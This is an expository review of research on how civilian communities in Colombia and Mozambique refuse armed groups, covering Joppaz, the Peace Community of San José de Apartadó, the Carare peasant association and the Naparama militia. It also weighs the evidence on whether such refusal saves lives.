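Joppaz shows how much people can do in disguise. In the late 1990s a paramilitary unit, the Bloque Metro, was fighting the FARC for the municipality of San Carlos. Many residents fled. Those who stayed kept off the streets after dusk, when the armed groups imposed a curfew, and avoided their neighbours, since anyone might denounce them. Paramilitaries kept trying to recruit boys at the high school, where several pupils were already gathering intelligence.

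Six students went to the Catholic Church's social ministry for help. With the church and the volunteer firefighters, they began holding evening gatherings in the street, where people played board games and drank hot chocolate from communal pots. Eight to ten people came at first, and later about 50. The gatherings broke the curfew, kept teenagers away from recruiters and worked against the distrust that led people to denounce one another. But nobody announced a refusal, and the players stayed out of the central square. An organizer described the gatherings to Masullo as civil disobedience with a "dissimulation mechanism".

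Masullo's study is about the form of such campaigns and does not measure how many recruits or informers the armed groups lost. Joppaz had only about 50 participants, so it probably did the armed groups little harm, which may have helped to keep it safe. Hallward, Masullo and Mouly (2017) write that campaigns in wartime commonly take subtle and indirect forms. If so, any count of campaigns is likely to miss many of them, because a disguise that hides a campaign from armed groups also hides it from researchers.

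### Ideas and the people who use them

Masullo argues that the war pushes people towards refusing, while their ideas shape how they refuse. People who believe violence is wrong will probably refuse without weapons. Those who have spent years in oppositional politics, for example in a communist party or a radical trade union, will probably refuse more confrontationally.

These ideas have an effect only when somebody connects them to the problem at hand and persuades others to act on them. Masullo calls such people political entrepreneurs. They may be village leaders or outside allies such as priests. They can't win a community over to just any idea. In Vietnam, early communist organizers who had studied in Europe or in French schools talked to peasants in terms that meant nothing to them, and at first failed to mobilize them.

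Because one household can undo a village's pledge, a leader has good reason to choose a form of refusal that most neighbours will accept, even if he prefers another.

Masullo did more than 150 interviews in 2014 and 2015 with participants, leaders, clergy and other outside supporters, and current or former combatants. Because people's memories may have changed, he also used newspapers and minutes from the time. He then compared Joppaz with San José, and San José with the Carare association.

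### Joppaz and San José

In both communities, paramilitaries were challenging the FARC, several leaders were dead and more than half the population had fled. The level of threat and the kind of armed group therefore can't easily explain why one community hid its refusal and the other announced it on billboards.

Neither the Joppaz students nor the people of San José took up arms, and in both places the Catholic Church had encouraged people not to. The students first thought of their campaign as resisting recruitment, and had more direct actions in mind. The church steered them towards the language of peace, and their evening gatherings came to resemble church events, with candles and white T-shirts. In San José, people who wanted to stay on their land asked the diocese how to do it. Local bishops were already promoting peace communities and neutral zones, and a community that took that name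 could hardly have formed a militia.

Masullo calls part of this "hoop" evidence. If the students had planned candlelit evenings for peace before they spoke to the church, that would have seriously weakened his explanation. They had not, so his explanation remains possible, but this does not prove it. He accepts that a largely Catholic town might have run the same campaign anyway.

San José also had a practical reason to stay unarmed, because outside supporters made nonviolence a condition of their help. A few residents told Masullo that they had privately thought about arming themselves but had not dared to raise it, because neighbours would have shunned them and many residents and allies would have left. They were responding both to other people's norms and to the risk of losing help they badly needed, and the interviews can't fully separate these two motives.

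The communities differed much more in their political history. Several organizers in San José had been active in the Communist Party or the Patriotic Union, a left-wing party that came out of peace talks between the government and the FARC. The Patriotic Union won more than 90 per cent of the village's vote in 1991. Some villagers had helped the FARC, but changed their minds about working with it after it used violence against them.

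San Carlos had a militant past too. In the late 1970s and 1980s its residents took part in strikes and protests against large infrastructure projects. The state repressed the movement, and paramilitaries threatened and murdered its leaders. Between January 1988 and October 1991 alone, 66 activists were killed in the region. A Joppaz organizer summed up the lesson as "The more oppositional, the worse". The students were not political, and the parish priest wanted activities that would unite the town and include even boys who had already joined an armed group.

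So people in both places had experience of oppositional politics. In San José enough militants remained to draw on that experience in 1997, while in San Carlos most of the leaders were dead or gone by the early 1990s. This fits Masullo's argument that ideas need people to put them into practice. But fear, as much as a lack of ideology, could also have made Joppaz cautious.

### Whether stronger organization explains the difference

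San José also had far more organizational capacity than Joppaz, with more local organizations, stronger allies and a longer history of acting together. Perhaps this capacity alone explains why it refused openly. One of the peace community's founders told Masullo that the Communist Party had taught her "the skills to organize people". He presents this as evidence that left-wing politics shaped the community, but it supports the explanation based on capacity just as well.

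This is why he needs the second comparison, between San José and the Carare association. Like San José, Carare had strong leaders and several active juntas, and it ran a complicated campaign. But it was less confrontational. Its members talked to every armed group, let fighters pass through, and agreed to ask commanders about an attack before denouncing it, whereas San José banned fighters from its hamlets and denounced them publicly. If capacity determined how confrontational a refusal was, the two should have been about equally confrontational.

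The left had been strong around Carare too. In 1976 a left-wing coalition won six of the ten council seats in Cimitarra, the nearest town. But it was active mostly in the towns, and the peasants of La India, the village where the association began, were less involved. Repression and growing FARC control then almost wiped out the legal left. David, one of the association's founders, still considered himself a Marxist-Leninist but never brought his ideology into meetings. Another leader told Masullo that belonging to no political group made dialogue possible.

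The comparison makes it unlikely that capacity alone explains how confrontational a refusal is. But it is weaker at ruling out the effect of outside support, which Masullo also counts as part of capacity. San José made its declaration in front of national and international witnesses, with support from a diocese and several religious organizations. Masullo describes nothing similar at the founding of the Carare association ten years earlier. A public declaration is more useful when powerful outsiders are listening, so allies, rather than ideology, may explain some of the difference.

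### Why the Carare leaders decided against arms

Early in 1987, paramilitaries called together the people of La India and gave them about 15 days to join the paramilitaries, side with the FARC, leave or die. Community leaders met and decided to stay and remain neutral, but they disagreed about whether to arm themselves.

Josué, the most influential of them and later the association's first president, wanted to form an armed self-defence group, as people had done in nearby Puerto Boyacá. David had belonged to small guerrilla groups during La Violencia and was ready to use that experience. According to Masullo, they believed they had the means to do it.

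Josué took the idea to Julio, who led the village's Adventist church. Julio answered that his people would help, but not with arms: "The Adventists don't kill." He had founded the church in the early 1960s, when settlers were still clearing the jungle, and it had organized much of their shared work. For years he had used it to teach people that getting involved with armed groups promotes violence.

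About 35 per cent of the village was Adventist, and many others had come to share the church's view. Josué knew that a refusal would fail unless nearly everyone joined, so he gave up on arms. He may not have become a pacifist himself, since the norm could influence him through what he expected his neighbours to do.

This is the study's best evidence that norms can keep a community from arming. The leaders raised armed resistance before the community settled on nonviolence, and they believed it was feasible, so a lack of means doesn't explain why they dropped it. The story doesn't flatter the association, and David didn't mention it when Masullo first met him, which makes it more believable. Almost every ordinary villager Masullo asked said they would have rejected arms, but this is weaker evidence because, as he concedes, nearly 30 years of nonviolence had probably shaped their answers.

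Jentzsch and Masullo later added people's previous experience to the explanation. They call a way of resisting "empirically available" if people know how to do it and believe it can work, and "normatively available" if those around them approve. La India's settlers had built their road together, petitioned the government and marched to the town hall, sometimes with success. Only a few men had experience of armed resistance, and they had gained it elsewhere.

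Masullo's three cases can't test his theory, because he used them to build it. He chose them because they differed in their form of refusal, then worked back and forth between the interviews and his argument. He also had no case of armed refusal, because the founders of Colombia's self-defence groups were often dead or in prison and the security risks were too great. He asks other researchers to test his claims elsewhere, and his 2022 paper with Corinna Jentzsch applies the argument to Mozambique.

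### Armed and unarmed resistance in Mozambique

From 1976 to 1992, Mozambique's governing party, Frelimo, fought a civil war against the Renamo rebels. In *Third Actors and Civilian Agency*, a chapter of her book *Violent Resistance* (2022), Jentzsch argues that communities form militias when the war around them reaches a stalemate and neither army can protect them. Masullo expects unarmed refusal in similar conditions. People may also start a militia after hearing that one has made a neighbouring village safer.

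The Naparama militia spread in this way in the late 1980s. A young healer, Manuel António, claimed that God had sent him to free Mozambicans from the war. He gave recruits a "vaccine", a plant medicine rubbed into razor cuts, which he said would protect them from bullets. Another healer, Nampila, formed units in Nampula province. Within a few years the militia had several thousand members.

In Nampula's Mecubúri district, Jentzsch and Masullo found the previous experience and approving norms that their theory predicts. People knew the government's village militias, and young men in one village already patrolled at night with knives, spears and arrows to stop thieves. In 1990 they brought in Nampila to form a Naparama unit. Traditional chiefs had used medicine similar to the Naparama vaccine before, so the idea was familiar. Custom also limited the violence, because the vaccine supposedly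 worked only for those who kept strict rules. One rule allowed blades and arrows but not guns, although members could later use guns captured from Renamo.

A community of Jehovah's Witnesses at Carico, in the neighbouring province of Zambézia, resisted Renamo without weapons. They refused to give the rebels food or labour, and after violent incidents they sent delegations to rebel bases to complain. Their religion forbade them to fight or take sides, and they had already resisted persecution by Frelimo in the 1970s. They faced the same rebels as the people of Mecubúri, in similarly contested territory, and knew that others nearby were taking up arms, so neither the character of the armed group nor ignorance of armed resistance can explain why they stayed unarmed.

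The evidence from Carico is thinner than the evidence from Colombia because Jentzsch and Masullo draw mainly on earlier accounts. Many residents had also fled, and those who stayed were probably the most committed. The Witnesses refused both sides, while the Naparama fought one side and worked with the other, so comparing them helps explain why people arm but doesn't show a community using arms to keep every side out.

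### How arming costs people their civilian status and their neutrality

International humanitarian law protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Jentzsch (2023), in *Civilian violent mobilization and the intensity of civil war in Mozambique*, argues that a farmer who patrols his village at night and works his fields by day is still a civilian in an ordinary sense. But he may be a lawful target while he is fighting. The exact limits are disputed, and an attacker in a war without uniforms may not try hard to work out where they lie. An unarmed community can at least insist that any attack on it is an attack on civilians.

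Arming also makes enemies more determined. A militia can deprive rebels of food and information, and the rebels may retaliate against everyone the militia is supposed to protect. The Naparama succeeded against Renamo at first, but the rebels got over their surprise and counterattacked, partly with militias that had healers of their own. António died in battle in December 1991, and the Naparama lost importance.

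Village defenders often need weapons, training or permission, and the government is the most likely source. Naparama units depended on local officials. District administrators were suspicious at first because Frelimo was a socialist party that had abolished traditional authority. They also wanted to be sure that António was not seeking political power. Once they trusted him, some party secretaries looked for recruits, and officials forced a few young men to join. In Sierra Leone the government went further and turned the Kamajors from part-time village defenders into a full-time force.

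In Peru, peasant patrols called *rondas campesinas* formed to protect villages and their property. They had little interest in national politics, but a patrol could still show the army which side a village was on. Jentzsch cites the political scientist Livia Schubiger's argument that communities may form militias to signal their commitment to the state. Villagers whom soldiers suspected of helping the Shining Path had reason to do this, because staying neutral would not have removed the suspicion and might have confirmed it. So a village can arm itself for purely local reasons and still end up on the government's side, as happened in the Ené Valley when the army began to retake it.

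The village may get little in return for its loyalty. *Continuity and Change of Community-Initiated Militias in Mozambique* (Jentzsch, 2025) recounts that the government never officially acknowledged working with the Naparama, and the programmes for demobilized fighters left them out. In 1994 several hundred marched to demand the same benefits as other former combatants. The militia reappeared in November 2022 to fight jihadist insurgents in the northern province of Cabo Delgado, but people now associated it more with the opposition than with Frelimo. Oxford Analytica's *Mozambique's Naparama militia turn against Frelimo* says it has become an anti-government insurgency.

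## The Peace Community of San José de Apartadó

San José de Apartadó is the best-studied village to have refused every armed group openly and without weapons. Its people founded a peace community in March 1997 and still live by its rules almost thirty years later. Armed groups have killed well over a hundred of them in that time.

### Why armed groups fought over Urabá

The village lies in the Abibe mountains, above the city of Apartadó in the north-western region of Urabá. Smugglers move arms and drugs through these mountains, and guerrillas long retreated to them. Masullo writes that whoever held the mountains had a military advantage over much of north-western Colombia.

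The money in the region was in the lowlands, where a banana export industry grew up in the late 1950s and 1960s. The region's population rose from 15,700 in 1951 to 77,000 in 1964. Plantation owners, ranchers, unions and landless settlers fought over wages and land, and the state did little to regulate any of it. The FARC and another guerrilla army, the Popular Liberation Army (EPL), built ties with the banana workers' unions. According to *Conmemoración masacre San José de Apartadó* (Unidad para las Víctimas, 2026), published by the government's agency for victims, local elites and the security forces used the unions' communist links as grounds for treating their members as insurgents.

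Local elites and drug traffickers brought paramilitaries into Urabá in the late 1980s. The EPL demobilized in 1991, which left the FARC as the only guerrillas around San José. In the mid-1990s, paramilitaries under the brothers Fidel and Carlos Castaño began trying to drive the FARC out. The paramilitaries also wanted the land. Jairo Castillo, a former paramilitary leader, testified that some men did the killing, others followed to buy up the land, and a third group then made the new ownership legal.

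This left the people of San José in a weak position. Villagers can usually bargain with an armed group because it needs their cooperation, but a group that wants them off the land needs nothing else from them.

### How the villagers came to declare themselves neutral

Paramilitaries killed several residents at a roadblock in February 1996. In August unidentified gunmen murdered Bartolomé Cataño, who had founded the village, and two days later paramilitaries killed a shopkeeper and burned his shop. Soldiers killed a farmer, Alberto Yepes, in front of his wife and children and presented his body as a guerrilla's. In September paramilitaries dragged four community leaders out of their houses and killed them in front of their neighbours.

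The villagers asked the state for protection. About 800 of them marched to Apartadó and moved into the city's coliseum, where they reported 22 killings and four disappearances. They went home after negotiating with a government commission, and gunmen then killed some of their leaders.

By early 1997 two massacres had emptied the centre of the village except for about three families. In some outlying hamlets paramilitaries gave people five days to leave, and in at least one they started killing after three days. Many residents fled to the cities. Others, most of whom had no money or nowhere to go, moved into the abandoned houses in the centre, because they could still reach their fields from there. They took care not to damage anything in case the owners came back.

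The bishop of Apartadó, Isaías Duarte Cancino, had suggested that communities could declare themselves neutral. His diocese supported the villagers, as did the Bogotá research centre CINEP, the Dutch peace organization Pax Christi and Apartadó's mayor, Gloria Cuartas. The villagers' closest advisers were the Jesuit priest Javier Giraldo and Eduard Lancheros, who later became a full member of the community. Both came from the Inter-Church Commission for Justice and Peace, a human rights organization. The villagers said they would go ahead only if the commission stayed with them.

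The residents met in the church and the health centre, often secretly, because soldiers and paramilitaries were in the village. Soldiers sometimes tried to come in and listen. The leaders and their advisers usually talked in private first and then explained the situation to everyone else. "It was they who understood what was and was not going on," one peasant told Masullo. All the residents could speak before they approved the declaration, but a fairly small group had shaped it.

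Álvaro Uribe, then governor of the department of Antioquia, wanted neutral zones where civilians would refuse to help illegal armed groups but would cooperate with the army and police. In the declaration they presented on 23 March 1997, the villagers instead treated the state's forces the same way as the guerrillas and paramilitaries.

### What members promise

Only civilian peasants aged 12 or older can join the community. They attend workshops on its history and rules, then live there for a trial period of up to three months before committing. Most of the rules keep armed groups from getting something useful, and each of these rules also counters an accusation that an armed group might use to justify an attack.

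| Rule | What armed groups lose | Accusation it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Members own and carry no weapons | Armed helpers in the village | That members are part-time fighters |
| Members give no information to any side | News of where their enemies are | That members are informers |
| Members give or sell no food or supplies to any side | Provisions | That the village feeds the enemy |
| Armed people may not enter the community's land | Shelter among civilians | That the village hides fighters |
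| Members take no disputes to an armed group | A way into local government | That one side runs the village |

Members apply these rules in everyday life. The community's shops refuse to serve anyone who carries a weapon or is known to belong to an armed group, including soldiers and police officers. Members won't work with coca or as day labourers for landowners with links to armed groups. The community also bans alcohol, because drunk people get into fights and may reveal information that an armed group wants.

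The promise not to give information to any armed group is the hardest for a commander to check, and the community makes it harder by publishing what armed groups do. Its statements often give the date and place where members saw armed men. Publishing a sighting tells every side at once and so favours none, but the men who were seen may not care about the difference between this and informing their enemies.

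Members elect an internal council every year. It meets weekly, manages the shared land and handles discipline. Council members also speak for the community in public, which makes them easy targets. The FARC killed one member, Ramiro Correa, in October 1997. Another, Aníbal Jiménez, who had written the community's anthem, died in a massacre in April 1999, and others took over both men's work.

Work groups grow food and other staples together, while committees handle matters such as health and education. Every member gives at least one day a week to shared work like clearing paths or sorting cacao. For several years the community exported baby bananas to Germany, and later it sold organic cacao to the cosmetics company Lush. Growing their own food is partly a defence, because armed groups have blocked the road and stopped food from getting through, and people who grow their own can hold out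 for longer. PBI-Canada's *PBI-Colombia accompanies Peace Community of San José de Apartadó* (2025) describes members still farming in November 2025, growing maize, rice, cocoa and sugar cane in two of the remoter hamlets.

The main penalty for breaking the rules is having to leave. Masullo's clearest examples concern compensation money. The community refuses government payments for murdered relatives while the killers go unpunished, and some members had to leave for accepting the money. Others left to take it. Expulsion is mild compared with what an armed group does to a suspected informer, but the rule is hard on poor families, who have to choose between the money and the community. Such strict terms may help explain why the community never took in the whole district. In 2014 it was present in at least 11 of San José's 32 hamlets.

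### How many people the community has lost

Almost at once, armed groups accused members of working for the enemy. Five days after the declaration, they began an incursion that lasted weeks and killed several people, including important leaders. Masullo compiles several counts of the deaths since then.

| Who counted | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Javier Giraldo | First nine months | 47 members killed |
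| CINEP | 1997 to October 2005 | 150 homicides |
| Amnesty International | First ten years | At least 170 killed or disappeared |
| Peace Brigades International | First fifteen years | 210 killed |
| The community itself | Up to March 2014 | More than 260 people lost to the war |

These counts do not all measure the same thing. Amnesty International included people who had disappeared. The community's figure comes from the names its members wrote on a five-metre coffin, which they carried through Apartadó on the community's seventeenth anniversary. Armed groups are unlikely to have killed another 50 members in the two years after Peace Brigades International counted 210, so the coffin may also have carried the names of relatives and neighbours who never belonged to the community, or who died before it existed.

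CINEP attributes 130 of the 150 homicides it counts, or 87 per cent, to the paramilitaries and the army. Peace Brigades International blames the state for a part in more than 90 per cent of the violence against members, a figure that includes more than killings. Masullo's year-by-year figures come from another research centre, CERAC, and cover the whole municipality of Apartadó from 1989 to 2010. Violence against civilians there peaked in 1996 and 1997 and was still high in 1998. The FARC also became more violent towards civilians between 1993 and 1999, although paramilitaries and state forces committed most of the killings. These figures include the city, so they can't show how the community's losses changed from year to year.

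Somewhere between one in 32 and one in 11 members of the community died in its first nine months, depending on which estimate of its size is used. Masullo says about 1,500 villagers decided to organize, while the Unidad para las Víctimas says 500 people founded the community. At Colombia's national homicide rate around 2000, about one in 1,400 would have been killed over a full year.

If Giraldo's and Amnesty International's counts are roughly comparable, the rate of killing then fell from about 60 a year to about 13. Each member's risk fell by less than this if the community was also shrinking.

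The FARC's killings are a smaller part of the total, but they show that the community refused the guerrillas too. On 6 October 1997 the FARC murdered Correa and two other members, Fernando Espinosa and Fernando Aguirre. The Comunidad de Paz de San José de Apartadó (2022) complained that the FARC had still not accepted even minimal responsibility for its crimes against the community. In November 2025 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), the court that the 2016 peace agreement set up to judge wartime crimes, issued an order that covered the murders. A former FARC commander had admitted responsibility, but the order mentioned only two deaths and repeated the guerrillas' claim that the victims had assaulted peasants outside the community. In *Threats and Controls Dressed Up as Peace Dialogs* (2026), the community objected to both points and insisted that it had never forced anyone to join.

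### The massacre of February 2005 and the break with the state

On 21–22 February 2005, soldiers and paramilitaries murdered eight people in the hamlets of Mulatos and La Resbalosa. Luis Eduardo Guerra, a leader of the community, died with his partner, Bellanira Areiza, and his 11-year-old son, Deiner. The killers also murdered another leader, Alfonso Bolívar, with his wife, Sandra Muñoz, and their children Natalia, five, and Santiago, two. The eighth victim was a man named Alejandro. According to the Unidad para las Víctimas, paramilitary commanders said the children would have become guerrillas if they had lived.

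A court in Antioquia acquitted ten soldiers of taking part in the massacre. Prosecutors appealed, and a higher court overturned four of the acquittals and found a lieutenant and two second lieutenants guilty as co-perpetrators. In March 2010 judges also convicted a former captain who had admitted his part. Courts have also convicted 20 paramilitaries. Human rights organizations asked prosecutors to investigate three generals and two colonels over the planning of Operation Fénix, the military operation during which the massacre took place, but the agency lists no convictions of anyone above the rank of captain.

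After the massacre, the national government decided to open a police station in the centre of San José. The community protested that this would make the village a target for the guerrillas and break its rule against armed people. In March 2005 Uribe, by then president, said that the community had good people but that residents were accusing some of its leaders of being FARC auxiliaries.

The members moved to farmland the community owned nearby, at La Holandita, and built a settlement they call San Josesito. They left behind a memorial of painted river stones, each with the name of someone who had been killed, and the army destroyed it. Moving kept the rule intact, but people who had organized to avoid displacement gave up their homes in the centre of the village to the police.

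The community had as little to do with the state as it could. It ran its own school and refused to help the government-linked National Center of Historical Memory document its history. A leader told Masullo that working with the center would legitimize the government's injustices. But the community never cut ties completely. In 2019 it gave its records of the killings to Colombia's Truth Commission, and in 2024 the JEP recognized 90 people as victims in a joint decision.

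The community also sought protection from outside Colombia. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for provisional measures, which are orders requiring a state to protect people in urgent danger. Colombia's Constitutional Court backed these requests in decisions in 2003, 2004 and 2007. The government offered police protection, but the community regarded armed police as a danger. An Inter-American ruling in 1997 had recognized that the presence of armed forces in the village put civilians at risk of retaliatory attacks.

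The measures did not prevent the massacre, but they gave the community and its allies abroad a legal standard for judging the government. It is hard to say whether that standard saved anyone.

### Threats and land disputes up to 2026

The strongest armed group around San José is now the Gaitanista Army of Colombia, which most Colombians know as the Clan del Golfo. It is the country's largest drug-trafficking organization. The community calls the group's members paramilitaries because it regards them as the successors of the earlier ones. The Comunidad de Paz de San José de Apartadó (2021) reported that the group had forcibly recruited two young people from the hamlet of La Unión.

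Two members of the community, Nalleli Sepúlveda and Edinson David, were murdered on 19 March 2024. The community blames the paramilitaries. A June 2024 newspaper article, translated by the Colombia Support Network, reported the community's warning that paramilitaries had begun a plan to exterminate it. Almost two years after the murders, the community said investigators had made no serious progress towards finding those responsible.

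Several current disputes are about land. Since at least October 2025, people whom the community calls invaders have occupied part of its Palmar farm in La Unión. The community says paramilitaries backed the occupiers' claim and said they would treat anyone who defended the community as a military target. A peasant who owned part of the property left the region in November 2025, saying he would rather save his own life and his son's. In January 2026 paramilitaries took loaded mules through another of the community's farms, at La Resbalosa, where there is a memorial to the people killed in 2005. On 9 March police officers entered San Josesito and refused to recognize its ban on uniformed officers.

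The government is also returning land in the same district. In April 2026 it returned about 40 hectares to the Múnera Durango family (Caracol Radio, *Familia víctima de desaparición forzada recupera predio en San José de Apartadó*, 2026). The family had fled in 1993, but the father kept working there until he disappeared in 1997. The region's land restitution office has returned more than 17,000 hectares in recent years and is working on over 3,300 further claims.

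Accounts conflict on whether the community wants reparation. The Unidad para las Víctimas says that the community applied in February 2026 to be recognized for collective reparation. A month later, the community restated that it would never accept reparation, because its dead were not merchandise. The agency may have confused the community with another local organization. For example, the agency says the community created San José's peasant association in 2021, but Caracol Radio's *Con paro, estudiantes piden retiro de base militar* (2015) shows that the association was already active in 2015.

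### Colombia in 2025 and 2026

The threats to San José are part of a wider decline in security. El Español's *Parra, el famoso cura que pelea por la paz en Colombia* cites the national Ombudsman's count of more than 107,000 people displaced and about 129,000 confined in 2025. Confined people can't leave their area because of armed groups or landmines, so they may be unable to reach their fields, the river or the school.

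Other counts are much higher. UNHCR's *Annual Results Report* (2026) gives 296,088 newly displaced people and more than 192,000 confined. In the ICRC's *Colombia 2025*, official figures for individual and mass displacement add up to about 323,000 people, and the figure for confinement is 176,730. The Ombudsman's displacement figure is only slightly larger than the official one for mass displacement alone, so it may leave out most families who fled on their own. UNHCR and the ICRC report that displacement and confinement rose sharply from 2024.

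President Abelardo de la Espriella took office in August 2026, after his predecessor, Gustavo Petro, had tried to negotiate with most of the armed groups. De la Espriella declared dialogue exhausted and ended talks with three groups that month, according to RTVE's *De la Espriella da por terminadas las conversaciones de paz total* (2026). Riedmann and Kröger report in *Zehn Jahre Abkommen mit der Farc* that he has had armed groups' camps bombed and that deep budget cuts are making the JEP's work harder. Avvenire's *Dieci anni dopo l'accordo di pace* (2026) reports that by late November armed groups were present in 527 municipalities, about half the country, and were carrying out an average of 3.4 attacks a day.

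The Clan del Golfo was not one of the three groups, but the new policy could still matter greatly in San José. In October 2025, according to the community, paramilitaries told residents of Mulatos that the only reason they had not yet killed the community's members was that the group was negotiating with the government. If so, the talks were protecting people who had no part in them. The group remains dangerous. On 31 July 2026, its members threatened four journalists in Apartadó, the Committee to Protect Journalists reported in *4 local journalists threatened by Colombia's largest drug-trafficking group* (2026).

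### Whether refusing saved lives or cost them

Death counts cover either the community's members or the whole municipality, so we can't use them to compare the community directly with neighbouring hamlets that obeyed armed groups. Any judgement about what would have happened without the refusal must rely on weaker evidence.

Many of the people who died in 1997 might have died even without the declaration. Armed groups were already killing villagers in 1996, before the declaration could have protected or endangered them. 1997 was also the worst year on record for the municipality as a whole. The Unidad para las Víctimas registers 12,899 abuses in Apartadó that year, compared with 7,295 in 1996, counting each harm to each person as one abuse. Most of the victims it registers there were displaced, so these figures reflect displacement more than deaths.

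But the declaration probably also got people killed. The accusations and the first incursion followed it within days, and armed groups had a list of leaders to look for. Some of the 47 people who died in those nine months would surely have survived if they had gone to Medellín or Bogotá. It is much harder to say whether they would have survived by staying and obeying, because the FARC and the paramilitaries were each killing people they suspected of helping the other.

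For most villagers, the realistic alternative was to leave. The paramilitaries had ordered them to go, and many of their neighbours did. The Múnera Durango family waited more than thirty years to get its farm back, and thousands of land claims in the region are still open. The peace community's members kept farming in the district for most of that time, though they also lost homes and had to move more than once.

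People who live nearby but don't belong to the community still live under armed rule. The community reports that in early 2026 paramilitaries summoned residents of the district to compulsory meetings, fined some of them and banned them from slaughtering or trading cattle. Some of these neighbours have resisted too. In 2015 about 200 pupils, supported by their parents, the juntas and the peasant association, went on strike to demand the removal of an army base 20 metres from their school. So even a good comparison between the community and neighbouring hamlets would be between different degrees of resistance.

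On this evidence, refusing probably led to more deaths than fleeing would have, and it is uncertain whether it led to more than obeying would have. It clearly let people stay on their land and govern themselves, in a place where the strongest armed group wanted them gone. Many of them thought this was worth great danger. An elderly founder, who had already lost everything in two earlier displacements, told Masullo that leaving again was out of the question.

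## How communities protect themselves, and whether it reduces killing

San José's losses alone can't settle whether organizing saves lives. Oliver Kaplan studied several Colombian communities closely to see how they dealt with threats, and compared all the country's municipalities to see whether the better organized ones had fewer killings. His subject is civilian organization in general, which is broader than open refusal, since a village can have an excellent council without ever refusing an armed group anything.

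### Six strategies and the killings they might prevent

Kaplan lists six strategies: avoidance, cultures of peace, dispute settlement, deception, protest and negotiation. People die in civil wars for different reasons, so a strategy that prevents some deaths may do nothing to prevent others.

Avoidance means staying away from the fighting. In the municipality of El Bagre, villages warn one another of danger so that people don't get caught in it, according to Peace Science Digest's *Colombia in Focus*, which summarizes research Kaplan did there in 2017. This protects people from crossfire and nervous patrols, but it does much less for someone armed men are looking for by name, because the men can come back. A warning network also spreads news of where fighters are, and a commander who discovers it may not believe that villagers use it only to stay out of his way.

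A culture of peace is a set of shared norms against using violence or helping those who do. If few young people join an armed group or carry messages for it, its enemies have less reason to treat the village as hostile. Such norms are hard to keep up when breaking them pays well, and one person who breaks them can bring suspicion on everyone else.

Settling disputes locally keeps armed men out of private quarrels. A farmer who wants his neighbour's land can falsely tell a commander that the neighbour feeds the enemy. If a council has already fixed the boundary, and other villagers accept its ruling, the farmer has less to gain from lying. But this works only while the loser of a dispute can't get a better result from the commander.

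Deception takes away an armed group's grounds for punishing people. A shopkeeper may tell both sides that he saw nothing, or a youth group may hide what it is doing, as Joppaz did. But if a commander finds out, the lie looks like proof of guilt, and he will probably trust the next villager less. A community that relies on being believed therefore has to be careful about deceiving anyone.

Protest gives an armed group more to lose by using violence. The newspaper reports that Kaplan collected include one from 1996 about peasants who prevented a guerrilla attack in Santander and one from 2001 about Nasa people who stopped an attack by the FARC. Crowds like these, or the guards who freed the mayor of Toribío, can succeed against a group that cares about its reputation, but a group that doesn't care, or that can act without outsiders hearing of it, has less to fear from them. Protest also shows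 an armed group who the community's leaders are.

Villagers may negotiate directly with a commander to persuade him that they are helping neither side, or to get him to drop a rule. Any agreement may last only as long as he is in command, since his successor can ignore it. Talking to one armed group can also look like treachery to another, which is one reason to talk to all of them.

### How the Carare association began

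The Peasant Workers' Association of the Carare River (ATCC, from its Spanish initials), based in La India in the middle Magdalena valley, combined most of these strategies but relied mainly on negotiation. *El orden desarmado* tells its history. Aguilera Peña, Restrepo Castañeda and Vargas Castillo wrote it for the Historical Memory Group, an official body that documented Colombia's war.

The FARC, the army and paramilitaries had each already tried to impose their own order on the Carare region. In the 1970s the left did well in local elections while the FARC ran cells, militias and its own system of justice in the villages. The army responded with curfews, mass arrests and torture. Under Colonel Néstor Espitia Sotelo it made peasants carry identity cards and report regularly to the military. The FARC then murdered people it suspected of helping the army, including some who had no choice.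 Paramilitaries from Puerto Boyacá reached the town of Cimitarra in 1982 and La India in 1987. They killed suspected guerrilla sympathizers while also offering villagers health care, schooling and communal shops.

One night in February 1987, a few leaders of the local juntas met in the back room of a house to decide how to answer the ultimatum to leave, join a side or die. Armed groups would have killed them if anyone had reported the meeting, according to *The Institution of the ATCC* (Kaplan, 2017), a chapter of *Resisting War*. The leaders decided against taking up arms and agreed that the villages would run their own affairs and take no part in the war. They went out in motor canoes to find the armed groups and tell them. Kaplan says the groups accepted this after many months of discussion.

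The association says it was founded on 21 May 1987. Its members promised not to collaborate in any way with any armed group. Aguilera Peña and colleagues describe rules under which the armed groups had to stop campaigning for their cause among the peasants, stay out of members' houses, and avoid using schools as trenches or farms as hideouts and battlefields. Like San José's rules ten years later, these protected people from suspicion as well as gunfire, because the next army patrol might take a family that guerrillas had visited for collaborators.

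The agreement covered only a limited area. One peasant recalled that the paramilitaries set the boundary at La Corcovada and the guerrillas set theirs at the mountain ridge. The guerrillas would respect the association on its own side of the ridge, but said they would kill members who crossed it. People who lived outside the agreed area had no promise that their neutrality would be respected.

In a 1989 document, the leaders appealed for public support rather than state protection. Aguilera Peña and colleagues explain that the local authorities were under paramilitary influence or had deliberately let the terror continue. Asking them for help would therefore have done little good and might have been dangerous.

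### What happens when someone is accused

The association's most distinctive work, which Kaplan calls conciliation, is defending people whom an armed group has accused of helping its enemy. Its leaders investigate the accusation and then take the person's case to the group. A resident who had needed this help told Kaplan in 2007 that he would be dead without it, adding, "Many accused owe their lives to the Association."

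An armed group has trouble judging an accusation on its own. The accuser may be honest, mistaken or settling a private score, and a commander from elsewhere may not know which. He may also think it safer to kill an innocent person than to let an informer continue. Local leaders know much more, including who has quarrelled with whom, where the accused man was that week and whether fighters visited his farm uninvited.

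But the commander also has to believe them, and he knows that they want to save their neighbours. Suppose, for example, that an armed group receives accusations against 100 people over several years, and thirty of them helped the enemy. The commander can't tell which ones did, and he kills anyone he thinks is more than 20% likely to be guilty.

| What the association does | People it vouches for | Share of them who are guilty | Innocent people killed |
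|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out of it | 0 | – | 70 |
| Investigates and vouches for those it believes | 60 innocent, 5 guilty | 8% | 10 |
| Vouches for all the innocent and 20 of the guilty | 70 innocent, 20 guilty | 22% | 70 |
| Vouches for everyone | 70 innocent, 30 guilty | 30% | 70 |

If the association does not intervene, the commander knows only that each of the 100 accused people has a 30 per cent chance of being guilty, so he kills them all. If it investigates carefully, he can trust its word enough to spare the 65 people it vouches for. He still kills the other 35, including ten innocent people whose stories the association could not confirm. If it vouches for everyone, its word gives him no information, and he kills all 100.

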